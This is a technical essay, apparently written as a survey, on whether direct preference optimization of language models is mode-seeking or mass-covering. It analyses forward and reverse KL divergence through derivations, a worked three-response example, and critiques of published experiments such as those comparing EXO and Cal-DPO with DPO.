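# Is Direct Preference Optimization Mode-Seeking or Mass-Covering?

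## DPO, its target distribution and the two directions of KL divergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to score well under it. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a lot of research on variants.

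Most prompts have more than one good response, and it matters whether a model still produces all of them after training. A mass-covering method gives probability to everything the ideal model would favour, even if that means covering some poor responses too. A mode-seeking method concentrates probability on some of the favoured responses and gives little to the others (a mode is a peak of a probability distribution). Researchers have applied both labels to DPO. Some argue that its loss approximates a divergence, and that minimizing this divergence spreads probability out. Others expect probability to concentrate on a few responses, because DPO lowers the probability of rejected ones. Both arguments start from the same short derivation.

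### The target distribution

A language model, or policy, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

To get from comparisons to numbers, DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

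$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins about 73% of comparisons between the two. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these win probabilities.

Simply maximizing the reward would be dangerous, because an estimated reward has errors that a policy can exploit. RLHF therefore maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number. For a single prompt, and leaving $x$ out of the notation, the objective is

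$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy to the reference.

Lambert solves this in a few lines. Write both terms as one expectation under $\pi$ and use $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

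The denominator is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. It does not sum to one, so divide it by its sum $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The result is the tilted target,

$$\pi^{\ast}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^{\ast}).$$

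Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximizing the regularized reward is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^{\ast})$. This holds for every policy, including those far from optimal. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that the equivalence also holds for a wider class of objectives, which divide the regularization between the policy and the reward.

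The running example is a prompt with three possible responses: A is evasive, B is the usual good answer, and C is an unusual answer that is just as good. The reference policy gives them probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, their rewards are $(0, 1, 1)$, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying the probabilities of B and C by $e \approx 2.718$ gives weights of 0.600, 0.815 and 0.272, which sum to $Z \approx 1.687$, so the target is $\pi^{\ast} \approx (0.36, 0.48, 0.16)$. Probability moves from A to B and C in proportion to their reference probabilities. Because B and C have equal rewards, B remains three times as likely as C for any $\beta$.

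$\beta$ does change A's share of the probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends 0.1 as the default starting value for DPO. At that value, the rewards in the example become factors of $e^{10}$, and A's probability under the target is less than one in ten thousand. Rewards have no natural scale, so the example is only loosely comparable to real training, but a small $\beta$ can make the target very concentrated before any model is fitted to it.

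### From the target to the DPO loss

Computing $Z$ for a real language model would mean summing over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula for the target backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\ast}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry depends only on differences, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains only the optimal policy and the reference policy. DPO puts the policy under training in the place of $\pi^{\ast}$ and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices:

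$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside the sigmoid is the margin. In gradient form, each pair contributes

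$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

so a descent step raises the log-probability of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one (the negative gradient on which the mode-seeking argument rests), and weights the pair more heavily when the policy ranks it wrongly.

In the example, the loss is lowest when the margins equal the reward differences, which are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over A, and 0 for B over C. Because probabilities must sum to one, these margins determine the policy, which is $\pi^{\ast}$. DPO and RLHF with the same reward reach the same policy if there are enough comparisons of every pair, the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and the model can represent any distribution.

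### Forward and reverse KL to the target

When a policy $\pi$ cannot match the target $\pi^{\ast}$ exactly, how we measure the mismatch matters. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\ast} \Vert \pi)$, takes its expectation under the target. A response that is likely under $\pi^{\ast}$ but that $\pi$ almost never produces contributes $\pi^{\ast}(y) \log (\pi^{\ast}(y)/\pi(y))$, which grows without bound as $\pi(y)$ approaches zero. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^{\ast})$, takes its expectation under the trained policy, so the contribution of such a response approaches zero. Large penalties instead come from responses that the policy produces but that are unlikely under the target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on reasoning and diversity in language models, uses the usual labels of mass-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking or "zero-forcing" for reverse KL.

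A policy that can represent any distribution would not collapse onto a single mode under either direction of KL, because both have $\pi^{\ast}$ as their only minimum. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" can obscure this. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models with rewards, describes reverse KL as allowing a policy to collapse onto a single mode without penalty. A response that the policy never gives does add nothing to reverse KL, but its probability has to go to other responses, which increases the divergence. In the example, a policy that always answers B has a reverse KL of $\log(1/0.483) \approx 0.73$, whereas $\pi^{\ast}$ has zero. The two directions still treat this policy very differently, since its forward KL is infinite.

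*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that forward KL guarantees diversity in a way that reverse KL does not, but the inequality applies to both. It bounds the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses) by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Because total variation is symmetric, the bound holds for KL in either direction. If either divergence reaches zero, the policy matches the target. The direction matters when a gap remains because the model family is too restricted, training stops early or the data are incomplete.

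### The penalty to the reference and the fit to the target

Much of the literature conflates two different divergences. The first, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the penalty in the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Together with the reward and $\beta$, it determines the target $\pi^{\ast}$. The second is the divergence between the policy and $\pi^{\ast}$, which describes how training approximates that target. By the identity above, RLHF minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^{\ast})$. DPO's loss need not do the same, because the derivation replaces the RLHF objective with a likelihood of pairwise choices that shares only its optimum. Ji and colleagues instead link the forward KL to a version of the loss that compares many responses, and *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) repeats that interpretation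 without qualification.

Roitman illustrates the confusion within a single chapter. When he introduces f-DPO, a generalization of DPO to other penalties, he notes that standard DPO uses a reverse KL penalty to the reference policy. He calls standard DPO mode-seeking because reverse KL, he says, concentrates probability on a few high-reward responses. A few pages later, when he introduces the method that Ji and colleagues proposed as a correction to DPO, he writes that DPO's loss "actually optimises a *forward* KL objective". This later statement is about how the policy is fitted to the target distribution. The mode-seeking label takes a property of fitting and applies it to the penalty, which contains no reward. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ alone gives the reference policy, however spread out that is.

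In the running example, the direction of the penalty alone does little to determine the optimal policy. With the forward penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$ and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is $(0.37, 0.47, 0.16)$, almost the same as with the reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$ the direction matters more, since the forward penalty leaves A about 6% of the probability and the reverse penalty leaves it practically none, but both targets put nearly all their probability on B and C in the same ratio of three to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that the regularizer shapes the target and also determines which divergence the optimization implicitly minimizes, so the classical mode-seeking and mass-covering labels do not carry over simply. The paper finds that with weak regularization and equal rewards, forward and reverse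 penalties both tend to specify concentrated targets.

The reverse KL penalty also does not guarantee that the target is narrower than the reference. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and three equally likely responses would have an entropy of 1.10. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the target has an entropy of 1.01 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has 0.90. The target is more even because the reference policy favoured an evasive answer and the objective moves some of that probability to the alternatives.

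### A policy that cannot reach its target

To see the two directions of fit come apart, the example needs a policy with less freedom. Suppose it has a single adjustable parameter $t$ and its probabilities are proportional to

$$\big(0.6,\; 0.3\,e^{t},\; 0.1\,e^{-t}\big).$$

At $t = 0$ this is the reference policy. Increasing $t$ makes B more likely and C less likely relative to A, so the policy can raise one good answer relative to A only by lowering the other. The target requires both to rise. Matching its ratio of B to A takes $t = 1$, matching its ratio of C to A takes $t = -1$, and matching its ratio of B to C takes $t = 0$. No member of the family equals $\pi^{\ast}$, so the family is misspecified. A neural network has far more parameters, but its responses share them too, and an update aimed at one response also changes the probabilities of others.

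Setting the derivative of the forward KL to zero shows that it is smallest when the difference between the probabilities of B and C is the same under the policy as under the target, about 0.322. This happens at $t \approx 0.345$. The reverse KL is smallest at $t \approx 0.62$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, $t = 0$ | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.90 |
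| Least forward KL, $t \approx 0.35$ | 0.548 | 0.387 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.87 |
| Least reverse KL, $t \approx 0.62$ | 0.495 | 0.461 | 0.044 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| Tilted target | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 |

The reverse KL solution gives B nearly its target probability but gives C little more than a quarter of its own. The forward KL solution gives B less probability and C more, because the two divergences weight C's low probability differently. At $t \approx 0.62$, that low probability adds 0.208 to the forward KL. This is more than the total because negative terms for other answers partly offset it. C contributes only $-0.057$ to the reverse KL, where the largest contribution comes from the evasive answer A, whose probability is still too high.

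The reverse KL solution also maximizes the original objective within this family, because $J = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^{\ast})$. Its regularized reward is 0.439, compared with 0.431 for the forward KL solution, 0.400 for the reference policy and 0.523 for the unreachable target. Giving up on C is the right compromise here if the goal is to maximize regularized reward, but a user who wants to see both good answers may well prefer the forward KL solution.

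The effect is mild. Even the mode-seeking solution leaves A with half the probability, and the mass-covering solution gives C less probability than the reference policy did. Both solutions have lower entropy than the reference policy, although the target has higher entropy than it.

### Three meanings of "mode-seeking"

That example uses "mode-seeking" in its classical sense, to describe where a misspecified model ends up. Ji and colleagues use it this way when they compare fits of a single-peaked distribution to a target with several peaks. A distribution fitted with reverse KL can settle on one peak, while one fitted with forward KL has to cover them all and may put much of its probability in the valleys between them. They call the latter behavior "mean-seeking". That term suits a continuous space, but there is no midpoint between answers B and C, so "mass-covering" is safer here. To argue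 that misspecification is realistic, they cite a proof that models that generate text one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the tilted form.

Whether minimizing reverse KL seeks one mode or covers several depends on the shapes of the distributions. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two by minimizing reverse KL, and the fitted Gaussian covered both components. They attribute this to the entropy term in the reverse KL, which favours keeping some variance.

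Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use the term differently, to describe how probability moves during training. They call an objective mode-seeking if it quickly builds up probability on a subset of the high-reward responses. Maximum-likelihood training, by contrast, raises the probability of all of them and therefore moves any one subset more slowly. This definition doesn't require a misspecified model. Their formal comparison of reverse and forward KL concerns categorical distributions, which are tables of probabilities like the one over A, B and C. They note that, given full data coverage and unlimited computation, the methods they study would in theory all find the same optimal policy. The difference they describe is in the path and speed of training, and it affects the finished model because training in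 practice stops after a finite number of steps.

People who worry that a trained model gives the same answer every time are usually concerned with a third property, how concentrated the final output is. The target itself can cause this concentration. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the running example, an unrestricted policy that matched $\pi^{\ast}$ perfectly would almost never answer A and would answer B three times out of four. By the classical standard, this policy neglects nothing that the target favours, and its concentration doesn't require a particular training path.

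An experiment by Omura and colleagues shows that changing the target can considerably change the diversity of a model's output, even with the same kind of pairwise loss. They changed the weight of the entropy term in the objective, which makes the target sharper or flatter, and left the rest of DPO's construction alone. After training Mistral-7B, they measured an output entropy of 1.32 with standard DPO, 0.98 with the weight reduced to 0.8, and 1.72 with the weight raised to 1.2.

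Much of the disagreement over DPO comes from switching between these meanings. A proof that its loss approaches a forward KL concerns where a restricted model settles, so it does not contradict an observation that probability moves quickly onto a few responses early in training. To conclude from low diversity that the loss is mode-seeking in the classical sense, one also needs to know how concentrated the target was.

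## Why DPO's loss becomes a forward KL when many responses are compared

The proof that connects DPO to a forward KL applies to a loss that compares many responses at once. Ji and colleagues derive this loss from the standard one by making two changes. They replace the pair with $K$ responses to the same prompt, all drawn from the reference policy, and the judge's choice with graded labels computed from a reward model. As $K$ grows, the gradient of this loss approaches the gradient of a forward KL. Standard DPO has $K = 2$ and usually one recorded choice per pair, so how well the result describes it depends on how much changes between that case and the limit.

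### The loss over K responses

Draw $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each response gets a label $q_i$ that depends on its reward and a prediction $p_i$ that depends on the policy:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta_r}}{\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta_r}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\big(\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\big)^{\beta_\pi}}{\sum_j \big(\pi(y_j)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)\big)^{\beta_\pi}}.$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between them, averaged over prompts and draws:

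$$\mathcal{L}_K = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^K q_i \log p_i\Big].$$

The coefficients $\beta_r$ and $\beta_\pi$ multiply to $\beta$. The first sets how sharply the labels concentrate on high-reward responses, and the second scales the policy's implicit reward. Standard DPO corresponds to $\beta_r = 1$ and $\beta_\pi = \beta$. With two responses, $p_1$ is the sigmoid of the margin, and putting all the label's weight on the chosen response recovers the DPO loss.

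*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from a guessing game. Suppose someone draws one response from the tilted target and hides it among $K-1$ responses from the reference policy. Given the rewards, the probability that response $i$ is the hidden one is $q_i$. Minimizing the loss trains the policy to guess which response was hidden. The paper proves that for any $K > 1$, the unrestricted policy that minimizes the loss is the tilted target. So $K$ can change the optimal policy only when restrictions keep the policy from matching the target.

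### Taking K to infinity

The argument is simplest with $\beta_\pi = 1$ and $\beta_r = \beta$, the case that Ji and colleagues discuss. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, suppose that ten draws match the reference policy exactly, with six copies of A, three of B and one of C. Each A has weight $e^0 = 1$ and each B or C has weight $e$, so the weights sum to 16.87. The labels on the six copies of A add up to 0.36, those on the three copies of B to 0.48, and C gets 0.16. These totals are the probabilities of the tilted target, because each response appears in the draws in proportion to its reference probability and is weighted according to its reward.

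The predictions work the same way. Each copy of A has weight $\pi(A)/0.6$, so the six copies have a total weight of $10\,\pi(A)$. The weights for all ten draws sum to 10, so each distinct response's share of the total is its probability under the policy. The loss therefore compares the target with the policy, even though every sample came from the reference.

Statisticians call this self-normalized importance sampling. It estimates an expectation under one distribution using samples from another, weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. Here we know that ratio only up to a constant factor $Z$, which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights.

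For general rewards and policies, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta} \to Z, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \frac{\pi(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)} \to \sum_y \pi(y) = 1,$$

provided that the reference policy gives some probability to everything the policy can produce. For large $K$, then, $q_i \approx \pi^{\ast}(y_i)/(K\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i))$ and $p_i \approx \pi(y_i)/(K\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i))$. Substituting both into the loss turns the average over reference samples into an average over the target:

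$$\mathcal{L}_K \approx -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{\ast}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] + \log K = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\ast}\Vert\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\ast}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log K.$$

Only the first term depends on the policy. The loss has no limit because $\log K$ keeps growing, so the paper's Theorem 3.3 is about the gradient.

At small $K$, the proportions of the sampled responses rarely match the reference policy, and the normalization introduces a bias. In the running example, the two good answers together receive an average of 0.51 of the label at $K=2$, 0.58 at $K=4$ and 0.61 at $K=8$, compared with 0.64 in the limit. The predictions of a policy equal to the target have the same bias, which is why the unrestricted optimum doesn't change. For a policy that can't reach the target, the biases need not cancel, and the loss may weight its errors differently from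 a forward KL. Real prompts are also much harder than this three-answer example. If only one response in a thousand earns a high reward, more than 99% of sets of eight responses contain none.

The proof thus needs responses from the reference policy, graded labels and a large $K$. If the pairs come from elsewhere, the ratios no longer cancel as they do above, and the limit is a different divergence. If the whole label goes to the best of the $K$ responses, then increasing $K$ moves the label towards the highest-reward response possible, however sharp or flat the tilted target is. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses standard DPO as the case in which the chosen response's reward is infinitely higher than the other's. A judge whose choices vary as Bradley-Terry predicts supplies graded labels only on average, over repeated judgments.

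This divergence has several names in the literature. Sun and colleagues call it the "backward" KL. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, generalize the limit to a family of divergences and say that DPO minimizes the "reverse" KL. They use that name because they always write the policy before the target. Both papers take the expectation under the target or its labels, so they agree with Ji and colleagues about the mathematics.

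### What setting $\beta_\pi$ to one leaves out

Ji and colleagues note that their results also hold for other values of $\beta_\pi$. The theorem does, but the divergence is then no longer between the target and the policy that people will use. In general the gradient approaches that of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\ast}_{\beta_r} \,\Vert\, \hat\pi\big), \qquad \hat\pi(y) \propto \pi(y)^{\beta_\pi}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\beta_\pi},$$

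where $\pi^{\ast}_{\beta_r}$ is the target tilted with $\beta_r$ in place of $\beta$. For standard DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, this compares $\hat\pi \propto \pi^{0.1}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.9}$ with a mild target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$. The distribution $\hat\pi$ is a flattened version of the policy that stays close to the reference. If training makes a response 1,000 times less likely, its weight in $\hat\pi$ falls by a factor of $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$ before normalization.

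This greatly weakens the mass-covering argument, because neglecting a favoured response is now penalised much less. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives about 75% to B and 25% to C. Consider a policy that has nearly dropped C, making it 1,000 times less likely relative to the other answers than the target does. Its forward KL from the target is 1.44, compared with 0.92 for the untrained reference policy, so by this measure nearly dropping C is worse than not training at all. The flattened divergence, which standard DPO approaches, is 0.028 for the same policy and 0.121 for the reference. By that measure, the policy has closed more than three quarters of the gap to the target despite nearly losing one of two equally good answers.

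The penalty still grows without bound as C's probability goes to zero, so in a strict sense the divergence remains a forward KL. But it grows a tenth as fast as the ordinary forward KL penalty, and at $\beta_\pi = 0.5$ it grows half as fast.

Flattening also changes how the loss treats bad responses. Sun and colleagues show that each response's weight in the gradient of the $K$-response loss is proportional to $p_i - q_i$, so a descent step pushes down any response whose prediction $p_i$ exceeds its label $q_i$. With $\beta_\pi = 1$ and large $K$, the terms containing $p_i$ average to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla \log \pi]$, which is zero for any policy. The remaining terms amount to weighted maximum likelihood, which lowers the probability of bad responses only by raising that of others. With a flattened policy, the average is under $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi$ and generally isn't zero.

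In the example, if each answer has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the ordinary forward KL pushes A's score down in proportion to A's probability under the policy minus its probability under the target. When A has fallen from 60% to 1%, this push is less than 2% of its original size. Under the flattened divergence at $\beta = 0.1$, the push is still about half its original size. So even in the many-response limit, DPO keeps pushing down answers that the policy has almost stopped giving.

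### The experiments with EXO

Ji and colleagues tested their account by comparing DPO with their own method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), which swaps the two distributions. EXO minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ over the $K$ responses instead of the cross-entropy with the labels, and by the same large-$K$ argument its gradient approaches that of the reverse KL. With $\beta_\pi = 1$, this gradient matches the direction RLHF would move the policy. For data with only pairs, EXO uses labels of 0.999 and 0.001, because a label of exactly zero would make the reverse KL infinite.

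The first experiment used GPT-2 large to complete film reviews from the IMDB dataset, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For each checkpoint, Ji and colleagues plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy, using 512 prompts with four completions each. EXO reached a higher reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. DPO improved when they moved from pairs of responses to $K = 4$ responses with graded labels, but got worse again at $K = 8$. They attribute this decline to the mean-seeking tendency of forward KL.

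A method that fits by reverse KL should do well on this plot if the model is misspecified, as in the earlier restricted example. Comparing at equal distance also rules out the possibility that DPO had just moved less. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the direction of fit matters, although it doesn't measure how many good responses either policy covers.

The decline at $K = 8$ is weaker evidence. It comes from one task and a small model, and Chen and colleagues found that using more responses helped. A model trained on the graded responses with their loss, the one in the theorem, scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, while a model trained with DPO on all six pairs of the four responses scored 7.38. If approaching a forward KL were holding DPO back, we would expect their loss to do worse than pairwise DPO. Graded labels contain more information than choices, though, which may have outweighed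 any harm.

As a second piece of evidence, Ji and colleagues plotted densities for one randomly chosen prompt. They sampled 256 completions from the reference policy and estimated how much EXO, DPO and the optimal policy each raised or lowered the density of these samples. EXO followed the optimal curve closely where the reference policy's probability was high, while DPO put too much weight on completions that were unlikely under the reference policy. The plots for six other prompts were similar.

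This looks like mass-covering, but all the samples in the plot come from the reference policy, so it can't show a trained policy concentrating on completions that the reference almost never produces. The horizontal axis is probability under the reference, and a completion in the low-probability tail may have a high reward. If the optimal curve uses the experiment's coefficient of 0.1, a reward difference of 1 changes a sample's weight by a factor of 22,000, so the curve depends on very few of the 256 samples.

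The largest differences appear on Reddit summarization (TL;DR) and on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpful dialogue. Here the model was Pythia-2.8B and GPT-4 judged the outputs. Ji and colleagues report these win rates over the reference model, in percent:

| Training data | Method | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| Preference pairs | EXO | 83.0 | 73.0 |
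| Four responses scored by a reward model | DPO | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| Four responses scored by a reward model | EXO | 88.5 | 83.5 |

The bottom two rows are closer to the theorem's conditions, and the gap between the methods is smaller there. DPO does much better in that setting than with pairs, although its loss is closer to the forward KL that supposedly hurts its performance.

### Other explanations for the gap

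GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per comparison, so each win rate has a sampling error of up to about five percentage points. That can't explain a 26-point difference, and EXO also scored much higher when the reward model was applied to 512 prompts (92.5% against 68.3% on TL;DR).

The headline comparison, however, uses $K = 2$ for both methods, so neither limit theorem applies. With pairs, changing the divergence changes how much each pair affects the policy. For a margin $m$, DPO weights a pair by $\sigma(-m)$ and EXO by $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,(6.9 - m)$, where 6.9 is the margin that matches the smoothed labels. If a pair's margin falls from 0 to $-5$, meaning the policy now ranks it strongly against its label, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99 under DPO but drops from 1.73 to 0.08 under EXO. EXO therefore gives little weight to such pairs, which could help a lot when some of the human labels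 are wrong. EXO also stops increasing the margin at 6.9, whereas DPO's loss with unsmoothed labels keeps falling as the margin grows. Both differences can arise even when the policy covers its target.

Tuning is another possible explanation. Ji and colleagues used $\beta_\pi = 0.5$ for both methods on summarization and dialogue, and supported this choice with a sweep that used EXO with a reward model. They gave DPO the same settings for fairness, but a value that suits EXO may be too high for DPO, whose usual default is 0.1.

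Judging by later results, Ji and colleagues' DPO baseline was probably weak. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. Their DPO models beat the reference model 71.2% of the time on TL;DR and 69.3% on Anthropic-HH. They beat the responses that human judges had chosen 57.6% and 59.4% of the time. Against those chosen responses, Ji and colleagues had measured 30.5% and 37.0% for DPO, and 55.0% and 51.0% for EXO. The comparison shows that DPO's score depends on the implementation about as much as on the choice of divergence. It doesn't show that DPO equals EXO, because the reference models and prompts may differ.

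I know of no wholly independent replication of the EXO comparison.

Han and colleagues come closest. They copied the DPO and EXO win rates from Ji and colleagues, but also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH themselves, using a range of divergences between DPO's and EXO's. The best setting was near EXO's end of the range, and its win rate was up to 20% or more above that of DPO's divergence. These runs closely followed the earlier set-up, including the evaluation prompt.

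The advantage is smaller in their experiments on larger models. They started from SimPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, and changed the divergence in its loss. Across four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. Even this gain may overstate the benefit of the new divergence, because they picked the best of several settings for it and took SimPO's scores from an earlier paper.

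### How later papers use the result

Xiao and colleagues use the forward KL reading to motivate Cal-DPO, which adds a squared penalty that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values. In their first theorem, they identify the contrastive part of the loss with a forward KL that has a "negative gradient". The theorem covers the case $\beta_\pi = 1$, where the negative part averages to zero.

Their second theorem, which would make Cal-DPO mode-seeking, is false as stated because the full Cal-DPO loss is not always an upper bound on the reverse KL. For example, if two responses have rewards of zero and reference probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the target equals the reference. A policy that gives each response a probability of one half then has a reverse KL of 3.91 but a Cal-DPO loss of only 1.18. The loss averages over the reference policy, so it gives almost no weight to a response that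 the reference almost never produces, even when the trained policy produces it half the time.

In the experiments, Cal-DPO's win rate against the reference model was about four percentage points higher than DPO's on both datasets. Cal-DPO's penalty also stops the chosen response's implicit reward from falling, which happens under DPO. This could explain the gain without any change in how the policy covers its target.

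*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* extends the argument to image generators. Its first theorem repeats the large-$K$ proof with whole denoising trajectories in place of responses, and again includes the flattened policy. Its proposed method, DMPO, is the counterpart of EXO. A second theorem equates DMPO's gradient with RLHF's, but only at $\beta = 1$, where the flattening disappears.

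The paper also illustrates the difference directly with a small diffusion model pretrained on a single Gaussian. The model learned from preferred points drawn from two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4, and rejected points drawn from a third location. After training with DPO, its samples avoided the rejected region and spread out over the rest, while DMPO's samples gathered on the larger cluster. The theory predicts this contrast, but the theorem doesn't explain it here because the preferred and rejected points came from distributions other than the pretrained model's.

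On real image models, DMPO's advantage over DPO varies with the base model. According to PickScore, which predicts human preferences between images, DMPO beat DPO on 73.4% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 51.5% with the larger SDXL and 54.5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A more capable model might be less misspecified, in which case a forward KL fit would hurt it less. The DPO baseline for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was also weak, since supervised fine-tuning beat it on all five automatic measures for the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of maximum likelihood, which also fits its data by forward KL, so the direction of the divergence can't fully explain DPO's poor results there.

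## What the loss measures when only two responses are compared

When $K = 2$, the expected DPO loss can be written exactly, without taking a limit, for any $\beta$ and any source of pairs. Up to a constant, it is a weighted sum of forward KL divergences between the true and predicted preference probabilities. The dispute over mode-seeking, however, is about the probabilities of the responses themselves, not of preferences between them.

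### A divergence between preference probabilities

Take a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt. Let $p^{\ast} = \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$, and let $p_\pi$ be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict, which is the sigmoid of the margin. With probability $p^{\ast}$ the judge picks $y$ and the loss is $-\log p_\pi$. Otherwise the loss is $-\log(1 - p_\pi)$. On average this gives

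$$-p^{\ast}\log p_\pi - (1-p^{\ast})\log(1-p_\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(p^{\ast} \Vert p_\pi) + H(p^{\ast}),$$

where the KL divergence is between two coin flips with these probabilities, and $H(p^{\ast})$ is the entropy of the judge's choice. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy. If $w(y,y')$ is the share of the data that consists of this pair, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{\ast} \Vert p_\pi) + \text{constant}.$$

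Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove this as the first proposition in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They describe DPO as a projection that finds the rewards closest to the true ones among those that some policy in the model family can express. Which rewards are closest depends on the pair counts.

They also call the projection "reverse-KL", without explaining the name. Most machine learning papers would call it forward, because the true probability comes first in each term. The name probably comes from information theory, where a projection is "reverse" if the search runs over the second argument of the divergence, as it does here.

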